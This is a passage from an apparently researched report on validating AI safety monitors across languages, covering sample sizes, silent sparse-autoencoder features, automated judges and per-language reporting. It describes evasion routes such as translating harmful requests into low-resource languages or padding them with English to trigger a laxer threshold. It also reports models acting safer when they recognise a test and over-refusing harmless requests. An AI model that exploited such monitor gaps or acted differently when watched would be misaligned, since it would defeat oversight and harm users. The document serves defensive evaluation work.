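For a limit of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 harmful examples. For a limit of 1%, it is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. A good approximation is 3 / p₀, which statisticians call the rule of three. Brom and Li derive 58 and 298 with a Bayesian method that treats every error rate as equally likely before the test.

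Testing many languages raises the numbers, because each test is another chance to be lucky. If a monitor had a miss rate of 5% in each of 23 languages, and the auditor tested 59 prompts in each, the chance that at least one language would pass without a miss is about 68%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% risk among the languages:

n ≥ ln(0.05 / 23) / ln(1 − p₀)

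| Claim, with no misses observed | Examples for one language | Examples for each of 23 languages | Total for 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 59 | 1,357 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 120 | 2,760 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 611 | 14,053 |

A set of examples that is large enough to choose a threshold may be far too small to certify it. If an auditor tested a monitor on 32 harmful prompts, as many as Aziz and colleagues used for calibration, and it missed none, the miss rate could still be as high as

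1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

Their test set has 572 harmful prompts per language, enough to support a much stronger claim. If a monitor missed none of these prompts in any language, the auditor could conclude that its miss rate is below about 1.1% in all 23 languages jointly.

These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor would often fail a test that allows no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of completing 59 prompts without a miss, and almost no chance of completing 120 prompts in each of 23 languages without one. A realistic test has to allow some misses. To show that the miss rate in one language is below 5%, the auditor needs 93 examples if the test permits one miss and 124 if it permits two. No sample size would support such a claim for the monitor in the worked example, which misses 25% in English.

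Exposing a serious failure takes far less data than ruling out a small one. In the worked example, 20 harmful prompts in the second language would usually be enough to expose the failure. If the miss rate were still 25%, as in English, the monitor would have only a 1.4% chance of missing ten or more of them. At the actual rate of 63%, the chance is 92%. The amount of data needed for certification is therefore not a good reason to leave a language untested.

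The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and typical of the requests that the monitor will meet. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one attack set contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end, so testing a monitor on 500 of them would show only how it handles that request. Machine translation can also make a sample unrepresentative. On a reading test in Tamil, the models that Du and colleagues examined were 15.3 points less accurate than in English when people had translated the questions, but only 6.2 points less accurate when a language model had. If harmful prompts behave similarly, a test using 120 machine-translated ones could certify a monitor for Tamil that is easier than what people write.

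Even a small mismatch between calibration and test questions can matter. Brom and Li calibrated a decision model to be right in 99% of the answers it accepted, using a method that should miss this target at most 5% of the time. On new questions from another part of the same dataset, the method missed the target 30% of the time.

### Wording for an English-only result

Suppose the auditor in the worked example tested 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless English prompts and saw exactly the expected error rates. The result supports a statement like this:

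At a threshold of 2.326, the monitor missed 250 of 1,000 harmful English prompts and flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. For this version of the model, and for English prompts like those in the test, the miss rate is below 27.4% and the false-alarm rate is below 1.2%, each with 95% confidence. The test included no prompts in other languages, so the error rates in those languages are unknown.

Without the last sentence, a reader will assume that the figures apply wherever the model is used. It would be wrong to write "the monitor detects 75% of harmful requests", because that omits the language. It would also be wrong to write "the AUROC is 0.983, so the monitor will work in the model's other languages", because how well the monitor ranks English prompts is not evidence about its alarms in other languages. If the auditor has separate evidence that the model shares its concept of harm across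 languages, the report can add, "This monitor may also rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in other languages, but its error rates there have to be measured."

If a monitor hasn't been tested on harmful Amharic prompts, a low number of alarms in Amharic doesn't show that misuse in Amharic is rare. The monitor's miss rate in Amharic is unknown, so the auditor can report only that it raised few alarms, which may mean that there were few harmful requests or that the monitor missed them.

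## What a silent dictionary feature shows in another language

Audits that use dictionary features often report an absence. The auditor picks features with labels such as "deception" or "dangerous request", runs the model on a set of conversations, and reports that none of the features fired, meaning that their strengths stayed at zero. How reassuring this is depends on the features' recall, the share of harmful conversations on which they do fire. By Bayes' rule, silence changes the odds that a conversation is harmful as follows:

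odds after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is harmful and a feature fires on 1% of the harmless ones. If the feature's recall is 95%, a conversation where it stays silent has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful. If its recall is 20%, the chance is about 1 in 120, hardly lower than the original 1 in 100. An auditor who knows the recall only in English can't tell which figure is closer for Amharic.

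### How a feature ends up at zero

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes the strength of each feature i from the activation h:

f_i = max(0, w_i · h + c_i)

The weights w_i and the constant c_i come from training. If c_i is −4, for example, the feature fires only when w_i · h is above 4. Some dictionaries also keep only the few dozen largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero. The decoder then uses the strengths to rebuild the activation. Its result, ĥ, is only approximate:

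h = ĥ + r

Here r is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct. The "dangerous request" feature can therefore stay at zero on a harmful request in Amharic even though the model represents the danger. The concept may be in r or in a feature that isn't on the auditor's list, or w_i · h may rise without reaching the cutoff.

### A concept lost in the reconstruction error

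*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, measures the fidelity of a reconstruction as

1 − ‖r‖ / ‖h‖

and notes that r is invisible to any method that works only with features. An auditor can compute this figure for each language from ordinary text, without any labels.

A dictionary can score well overall and still leave a large r. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained dictionaries for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the dictionaries' reconstructions replaced the original activations, the models kept more than 97% of their ability to predict text by the usual measure. But the Llama dictionaries explained only 76% to 78% of the variance in the activations, leaving nearly a quarter outside the features. The researchers measured this on a sample of the training mixture and on English Wikipedia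 articles, but not separately for the eight languages they studied.

One study does report the error by language. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examines spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B and reports a mean squared error on one task of 0.136 in English and 0.798 in Chinese. The features explained 99.96% of the variance in English and 99.65% in Chinese. Although both percentages are high, the unexplained part is almost nine times as large in Chinese, and a concept that accounts for 0.3% of the variance could be entirely inside it. The dictionaries were trained on only a few hundred thousand tokens of one kind of task. The description doesn't make clear whether each language had its own dictionary. If each did, English-only training can't be the reason for the gap.

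*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English represent the rarer features of other languages weakly or not at all. The researchers built pairs of dictionaries that differed only in whether they were trained on English Wikipedia or on Wikipedia in 21 languages, then used them to steer models into answering in a chosen language. At the best layer of Gemma-2-9B, steering worked 54.4% of the time with the multilingual dictionary and 52.2% with the English one. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, it worked more often with the English dictionary (60.9% against 57.0%), although the multilingual one gave slightly better translations.

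These differences are too small and mixed to show that English dictionaries lose much. The paper reports 2.1 billion training tokens per dictionary, but its stated number of training steps gives about 123 million, or 6 million per language, so more training might have widened the gap. The procedure also adds r back to the activation afterwards, so it doesn't test what r contains. Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries, provides clearer evidence of loss. Languages were less distinct in its features than in the raw activations at every layer, which the researchers attribute to mostly English training data and the dictionaries' design. But the lost information was about language, and nobody has run the same comparison for information about harm.

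### A concept carried by an unlisted feature

The best reason to expect a feature with an English label to fire in other languages comes from research on grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained dictionaries on mostly English text for Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained classifiers to detect concepts such as plural number, past tense and gender in up to 23 languages, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. The overlap between languages was as high as 50% of the combined set, so two languages with that overlap share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

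The classifiers depended on these shared features. When the researchers removed every feature influential in at least two languages, the Llama classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. English training text was therefore enough to produce features that work in Turkish and Hindi.

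However, grammar is an easy case. Nearly every sentence has a singular or plural noun, so a dictionary gains a lot from a feature for number, while requests for help with a poison are rare in any training text. The 23 languages are also the ones Aya's developers chose to support, and they don't include Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba.

Other features belong to a single language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The count is little evidence about safety, because a feature qualified only if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in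 its language. A feature for threats in Hindi would be far too rare to qualify.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for safety features directly. They translated 7,745 risky questions about technology from English into seven other languages and had language models judge whether each answer was harmful. For each language and layer, they ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about that verdict. They compared the top five features for each pair of languages by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either.

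English shared the fewest features with the other languages. In the late layers, where the features were most informative, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.125 in Qwen. Two lists of five features that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.111, so English typically shared about one feature at best. Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.515 in Qwen, or between three and four shared features. An auditor of Qwen's behavior in Arabic might do better with a list built from Russian examples than with one built from English examples.

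The best layer also differed by language. In Llama, the features associated with harm were most informative at layer 19 for English and between layers 26 and 31 for the other seven languages. Each layer has its own dictionary, so an auditor who chooses a layer using English data may search the wrong dictionary when auditing Hindi.

These results don't show that the English features stay silent in Hindi. A feature that ranks first in English could rank sixth in Hindi and still fire reliably, and the study doesn't report how often it fires. Also, the labels describe the model's answers, and every question in the collection is potentially harmful. A "harm feature" here therefore helps predict whether the model will give a harmful answer, which is different from recognizing a harmful request.

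The same caution applies to the paper's claim that in Llama and Qwen, features associated with harmless answers depend more on language than those associated with harmful ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar infer that refusal is harder to transfer between languages than the detection of harm. Their late-layer figures suggest the opposite, because the highest overlap between any two languages was lower for harm features than for harmless ones, at 0.081 versus 0.144 in Llama and 0.515 versus 0.598 in Qwen. In both models, the harm features were also most similar to the features that identify a language in these layers. For an audit of late-layer harm features, these measurements are a better guide than the general claim, and they give more reason for concern.

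Even within English, one feature can fire in place of another. A general mathematics feature may stay silent on a page of algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead, an effect called absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites absorption as a reason not to treat an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent. A feature for dangerous requests could be silent in Hindi for the same reason, if the dictionary has a separate one for Hindi.

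### A listed feature that responds too weakly

The encoder's cutoff can turn a moderate loss of signal into complete silence. Suppose w · h averages 6 for harmful English requests and 0 for harmless ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and c is −4. The feature fires on about 98% of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. If the average for harmful requests in another language is only 3, with the same standard deviation, the feature fires on 16% of them.

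In that language, w · h still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.983. The AUROC of the feature's strength is only about 0.58, because most harmful and harmless requests are tied at zero. A builder can lower a probe's threshold, but no threshold on the feature's strength can separate the tied requests. To separate them, the auditor has to read w · h + c in the encoder, before the cutoff.

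The figure of half the signal is invented, but there is some evidence for the effect. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite a 2025 study by Xuan, Huseynov and Zhang, who found that features activate less strongly in medium- and low-resource languages than in English.

Features also fail to fire on some relevant English texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that had made a feature fire, then counted how many of them also did. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored highly on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations weren't the reason, since human reviewers rated 79% of the new texts that failed to make a feature fire as indistinguishable from real triggers, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real triggers.

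Most features did well on this test, so a feature's silence in English is often informative. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A larger dictionary may therefore give the auditor more precise labels but make a feature's silence less reliable as evidence. Tian and colleagues left out any feature that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens of mostly English text, which could exclude many features for dangerous requests.

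### Telling the causes apart

Running the same kind of test in each language would show whether a feature's silence is informative there. For Amharic, native speakers could write harmful requests and harmless ones that use similar words, and the auditor could count how often the listed feature fires on each set. To show a recall above 95%, the auditor needs at least 59 harmful requests and no misses.

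If recall is low, the auditor needs to find out why, because each cause has a different remedy. A good start is again a probe trained on raw activations in the target language. If it fails on new requests, a better dictionary probably won't help. If it succeeds, its weights v give a direction along which to measure the loss. The probe's score before the constant splits exactly into two parts:

v · h = v · ĥ + v · r

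The gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests splits in the same way. If the gap is 4 in h and 0.5 in ĥ, the features rebuild only an eighth of it. This fraction is more informative than the overall error, which can be small even when r contains the whole difference between harmful and harmless requests.

However, a small gap in ĥ has two possible explanations. If a listed feature responds too weakly to fire and no other feature fires in its place, its contribution also ends up in r. Measuring the feature's response before the cutoff is applied distinguishes the two explanations.

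| Cause of silence | Harm gap in ĥ | Search through all features | Listed feature before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has no feature for the concept | Small | Finds nothing useful | Similar for harmful and harmless requests |
| An unlisted feature carries the concept | Large | Finds that feature | Often similar for both |
| The listed feature responds too weakly | Small | Finds nothing useful | Higher for harmful requests |

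In the first case, the builder needs a dictionary trained on text in the target language. In the second, the auditor can add the missing feature to the list. In the third, a lower cutoff may be enough. Real failures can combine these causes. For example, an unlisted feature may account for half of the gap, with the rest in r.

The search through all features uses labelled requests in the target language, as Upadhyaya and Sikdar's ranking did, and can easily turn up coincidences. With five harmful and five harmless requests, a feature that fires at random on half of all requests has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on exactly the harmful ones. In a dictionary of 32,768 such features, about 32 would do so. Most features fire much less often, so the real number would be lower, but any feature found this way still needs to be tested on requests not used in the search. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate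 the evidence for a label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and ask for tests on hard negatives before calling it strong.

An auditor with enough labelled requests to do all this could use the probe instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe whenever the target is known in advance, and consider features more useful for open-ended discovery. But in one commercial system, where the messages were partly in Japanese, classifiers built on features outperformed probes on raw activations.

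### Dictionary features at Rakuten

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built with Rakuten to flag personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese, so that the system could remove them before processing the message further. For privacy reasons, the team could train it only on synthetic messages.

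The team ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and decomposed the activations at layer 12 with a dictionary of 32,768 features, trained on a mixture of English and Japanese text. A classifier used the feature strengths to decide whether each token was personal information. On real messages from Rakuten's platform, with English and Japanese combined, it found more of the personal information than classifiers that read the raw activations. It also lost less accuracy in the move from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten deployed it.

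This system shows that dictionary features can be useful in practice outside English, but its design avoids two of the causes of silence. Its dictionary was trained on Japanese text, so Japanese concepts are less likely to be lost in r. Its classifier learned from labelled examples which features to use, so no one had to guess them from English labels. An auditor who takes an English dictionary and checks a few named features in Japanese has neither advantage.

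The comparison by language is also weaker evidence than the production test. Classifiers using dictionary features beat those using raw activations in Japanese alone and in the mixed setting, but not in English alone. These results come from synthetic messages like those used in training. The Japanese test also used a different version of Llama, a somewhat different dictionary design, and four times as many features relative to the size of the activations. Any of these differences, as well as the language, could explain the advantage in Japanese.

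Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work, but it also reports that a smaller language model it fine-tuned for the task matched the feature-based classifier when a detection had to cover the personal information exactly, and beat it when covering half was enough. The production figures combine English and Japanese, so they don't show how much personal information the system misses in Japanese messages.

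## Whether speakers of low-resource languages face gaps that nobody sees

A monitor that misses harmful requests in Amharic does no damage if the model refuses those requests anyway, or if another check catches the answers. A gap goes undetected only when the model misbehaves and neither the internal monitor nor any other check flags it. Researchers have mostly measured these failures separately, on different models and with different prompts, so the claim that undetected gaps exist is an inference from several studies.

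When a monitor fails in one language, the harm can reach people who don't speak it. Speakers of Yoruba are the most likely targets of a scam written in Yoruba, but someone who knows only English can also use a free translator to put a request for malware into Yoruba and translate the answer back. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which such attacks on GPT-4 succeeded almost 80% of the time when the attacker could try several low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

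### How models behave outside English

By February 2025, government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union had tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human raters found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Both models scored within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language.

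Larger gaps appeared in particular languages and kinds of prompt. On one model, attempts to override instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On the other, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. 98 such attacks worked in Korean but not in English, and 29 worked only in English. In French, the models scored within about one point of their English results overall, but 8 to 10 points worse against these attacks and 6 to 8 points better at protecting private information. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points within one category. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other.

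Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were unrelated to the question, and some were unreadable, not because the model refused. If a later version gets better at Telugu but doesn't learn when to refuse in it, the same prompts could produce instructions that help someone do harm.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B gives more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. The test used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small safety classifier flagged none of the English answers as unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages: 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 5 in Tagalog. Of the 35, 24 were responses to the 25 requests that include a supporting text.

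The Tagalog result alone is weak evidence. If the model were equally safe in both languages, a difference as large as 5 against 0 would occur about 6% of the time (two-sided Fisher test), and one as large as 8 against 0 about 0.6% of the time. Gaikwad's pooled test gives 0.13%, but it treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. No native speaker checked the labels, so some of the 35 may be classifier or translation errors.

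*LSR* (2026) reports a much larger gap for a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Fourteen prompts per language are too few to rank the four African languages, but the drop from 90% to 35% is too large to be explained by chance.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates and filled them with harmful terms to produce matching prompts in English and 59 other languages. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer, as judged by a language model.

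| Model | English | Average of 59 languages | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 16.8% |

Llama was less safe in English than in the average translated language. With the original English wording it failed even more often, 13.0% of the time, and only Yoruba, Nepali, Japanese and Bengali were worse. The English prompts built from templates are a fairer comparison, and on these Llama failed less often than it did in 15 of the 59 languages. Those 15 include Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, but also Japanese, Korean and Finnish, so we can't predict where a model will fail from a language's resource tier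 alone.

The 1.9% average for Apertus-v1.5 conceals much worse results in Yoruba (15.5%) and Hausa (11.1%). When the researchers replaced generic harmful terms with local names and groups, the Hausa figure was 38.6%, although that set covers fewer requests. People checked prompts in only 11 of the languages, none of them African or South Asian, so faulty prompts may account for part of these figures.

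Models do misbehave more in some low-resource languages, but how much more depends on the model. Qwen3.5's highest rate across the 59 languages was 1.2%, in Zulu, so a monitor that failed in Zulu would miss few direct requests on that model.

### Whether the monitor would stay silent

The evidence on the monitor is mixed. Balani and Panda's English probe performed close to chance in Amharic when the harmless prompts sounded harmful, while Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from ten high-resource languages ranked prompts fairly well even where models seldom refused. Neither study examined a monitor in commercial use. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that *LSR* tested. But those probes are meant to detect cyberattacks, whereas the African-language failures in *LSR* include advice on violence and poisons, so the gap in refusals doesn't show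 that the probes fail too.

A model's refusals and a monitor that reads only the prompt, such as Balani and Panda's probe, may also fail for the same reason. If the model only weakly represents the danger of a request, the probe has little to detect and the model is less likely to refuse. A monitor that also reads the answer could still detect the danger, if it works in the language of the answer.

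### Automated judges and other checks

Developers can have another language model read the answers, and most of the studies above relied on such a judge. In the joint exercise, human raters who reviewed the judge's labels disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In each of the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed with at most 5%.

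Japan's institute published the breakdown for 400 prompts. Its raters found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had passed 40 of them. They found 30 of the other model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had passed 19. The judge never failed an answer that the raters found acceptable. A developer who relied on the judge would therefore have reported unacceptable answers to about 10% of prompts for the first model and 3% for the second, when the raters found about 20% and 8%. The raters could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true error could be larger.

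The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer and harmful details that came at the end, such as advice to pass secret defence information through a messaging app. Japanese has plenty of text on the web, so these problems aren't confined to low-resource languages.

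Automated judging can hide gaps between languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), an early account of the same exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers then found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

Newer judge models do better. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had native speakers review 320 of a current model's verdicts in each of five Indian languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the speakers' agreement with the model was at least 0.85 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the judge may have a few specific weaknesses in Telugu rather than a general one. For many languages, nobody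 has compared a judge's verdicts with those of native speakers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, native speakers checked harm labels in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

Simpler filters can fail too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose developers used a language model to translate harmful text for training. When the model refused in Swahili, a filter that searched for English refusal phrases let the refusal through as a harmless example. In an Amharic trial, a second filter rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The team sensibly switched that filter off for the languages with the least text and relied on its remaining checks, but this left those languages with one fewer safeguard.

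### How failures compound

The share of harmful requests that get past both the model's refusals and its monitor is

P(not refused) × P(missed, given not refused)

As an illustration, take Aziz and colleagues' average refusal rates, which leave 12.1% of harmful requests unrefused in high-resource languages and 56.1% in low-resource ones. For the monitor, take the invented miss rates from the earlier threshold example, 25% in English and 63% in a second language. If the two failures are independent, the results are

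0.121 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03 and 0.561 × 0.63 ≈ 0.35

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 30 would get through in the first case and 350 in the second. In the second case, refusals fail less than five times as often and the monitor fails two and a half times as often, but together they let through almost twelve times as many requests. If a judge missed 53% of harmful answers, the combined figure for the two models in Japanese, about 19% of the requests would still go undetected in the second language.

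Independence is unlikely if one weak signal causes both failures. With a and b for the shares that the model and the monitor let through, the share that passes both must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

In the high-resource case, between 0 and 12.1% of harmful requests would get through. The figure would be 12.1% if the monitor missed every request that the model failed to refuse. In the low-resource case, the range is 19.1% to 56.1%, so nearly a fifth of harmful requests would get through even if the monitor did best on the requests that the model failed to refuse.

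If the safeguards' failures are correlated, more gets through in both cases, but the ratio between them shrinks. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, about 7% gets through in the first case and 43% in the second, so the ratio falls from twelve to about six. An audit that multiplies two separately measured rates could therefore badly overstate how well the safeguards work together, even in English.

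Harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, which could make refusals and monitors fail on the same prompts. But Aziz and colleagues' results for Qwen in Amharic are less bleak than the illustration. The model failed to refuse 95.6% of harmful prompts and the classifier missed 16.4%, so between 12% and 16.4% would get past both, however the two failures are correlated. That classifier was trained on data from ten languages, and an English-only monitor might miss more.

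### False alarms on ordinary requests

A monitor that flags too much can also harm people. If it blocks requests, its false alarms would add to the models' own refusals. Garg and colleagues found that four models refused 6.9% of everyday instructions in the five Indian languages. At that rate, someone who sends 200 ordinary requests a month would get about 14 refusals. When the researchers told the models that the conversation was a safety test, the rate rose to 11.3%, while the English rate rose by only about one percentage point. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a worst case in which a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

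Models sometimes refuse harmless requests more often in English than in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues paired their harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, and seven of the eight models refused the harmless prompts more often in English than in the other languages on average. The exception was Llama, which refused 0.7% of them in English but an average of 7.7% in the other languages, including 27.8% in Dutch. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of these refusals may have been justified. The harmless prompts were also meant to resemble harmful ones, unlike Garg and colleagues' everyday instructions, so a model might be too lenient with suspicious requests in a language and still too strict with ordinary ones.

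Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks in a language where the monitor is weak can sharply increase the number of harmless prompts it flags. In Balani and Panda's hard test in Swahili and Telugu, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, such a monitor would have to flag about 32% of harmless prompts that sound harmful to keep its miss rate at 25%. This would affect people such as nurses who ask about overdoses and students who ask about massacres. Schwarz found the same kind of trade-off in English, but it is worse in languages where the monitor is less able to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

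Lucas and colleagues argue that models both produce more harmful content for speakers of low-resource languages and help them less with legitimate requests. Their example is a Javanese student who asks about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets a full answer. They attribute the unequal treatment in Javanese to GPT-5, but they cite a 2024 source that tested GPT-4, so the example is weak evidence about current models. Their argument doesn't depend on the example. A developer who reduces harmful output by refusing more legitimate requests, or does the reverse, only shifts the harm from one group of users to another.

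### Reasons to think the worry is overstated

Testers found most of the gaps described above without access to a model's internals. Gaikwad's test took about two hours on a laptop, so a developer has little excuse for not running something similar. *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, from tech.africa, describes a new collection of prompts in African languages, though its makers have published no results for any model. Developers also know about the problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses weaker safeguards in lower-resource languages and the joint exercise's findings on automated judges.

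Language may also be a smaller problem for monitors than other changes in their input. Wiryadi's probes lost much more accuracy on realistic conversations than on Indonesian translations, and the simplest Gemini probe missed 99% of attacks in long English prompts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists other problems unrelated to language, such as monitors becoming outdated when the developer updates the model. A team with limited time could reasonably fix these problems first, since that would help speakers of every language.

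These are good reasons not to treat language as the only threat to a monitor, but the gap remains. A test of refusals measures how often the model misbehaves, not how often the monitor flags it, and developers add monitors to catch requests that get past the refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues found that standard jailbreak wordings raised Apertus-v1.5's rate of unsafe answers from about 2% to 24.6% across the languages they tested, so good behavior on direct requests doesn't make the monitor redundant.

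Behavioral tests can also hide differences between languages. When Garg and colleagues announced a safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which closed the gap between them. Ordinary tests are less explicit, and subtler cues had a smaller effect. But a model that recognizes a test could still look equally safe in Hindi and English, then treat Hindi speakers worse in everyday use.

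People who test in English can see when a monitor fails on long English prompts, and Google's team found and repaired that fault. The team has published nothing that would reveal a similar fault in Amharic. The two problems can also combine, because a long conversation in Amharic differs from the training data in both length and language. A monitor could lose less performance in Amharic than on long prompts, yet the loss could last longer because fewer people are looking for it. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of language-model safety and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

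### No documented incident

None of these studies documents a real incident traced to an English-only internal monitor. The harmful answers they report come from tests, most of which involved no monitor. The studies didn't search incident records, so such a case may exist, but for now the danger is a prediction based on measured weaknesses.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Gaikwad points out that incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so a fraud against Hausa speakers is less likely to enter them than one against Americans. To blame a monitor, an investigator would also need to know that it was running, which languages its builders had tested, and what score it gave the request. Outsiders seldom know any of this.

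## Proposals for validating and reporting by language

If a developer tested its monitor in Hausa or Telugu and published the results, outsiders could judge how well it works for speakers of those languages. Researchers have tried several testing methods, and the Frontier Model Forum has recommended that developers report safety results for each language. Neither the researchers nor the Forum has set out a complete procedure for an internal monitor, so a developer who wants one has to combine their work.

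### Methods that researchers have tried

Schwarz's matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests were in English, and Balani and Panda's were machine-translated. For an audit, native speakers should write both prompts in each pair, as in the extension of LoDNA suggested earlier. A Swahili speaker could match a request for help opening a fake bank account with a question about how to recognize one, using the same word for "fake". A second speaker who hasn't seen the labels would then sort the prompts into harmful and harmless, and the developer would drop any pair this speaker gets wrong.

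Aziz and colleagues needed only a few labelled examples in the target language to set a threshold, but they were aiming for a good balance of errors on a test set. A deployed monitor has to keep false alarms on ordinary traffic very low, which takes more data. Suppose a developer collects 100 harmless Swahili messages and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The false-alarm rate on new messages will average about 1%, but there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 1,000 messages and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds for each language. If the system picks the threshold by detecting a message's language, an attacker can pad a Swahili request with English sentences to get the English threshold.

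Training on several languages restored most of the performance that Datta and colleagues' detector had lost, but it makes the test results harder to generalize. Once Swahili is in the training data, a good Swahili score is weak evidence of good performance in Sinhala. To estimate performance in a new language, a developer could train the monitor on all but one of its languages, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each language. Verma and colleagues did a simpler version by keeping half of their languages out of training. The estimate will probably be too favorable, because it depends on how closely the new language resembles the tested ones, and developers tend to have data for the languages that models handle best.

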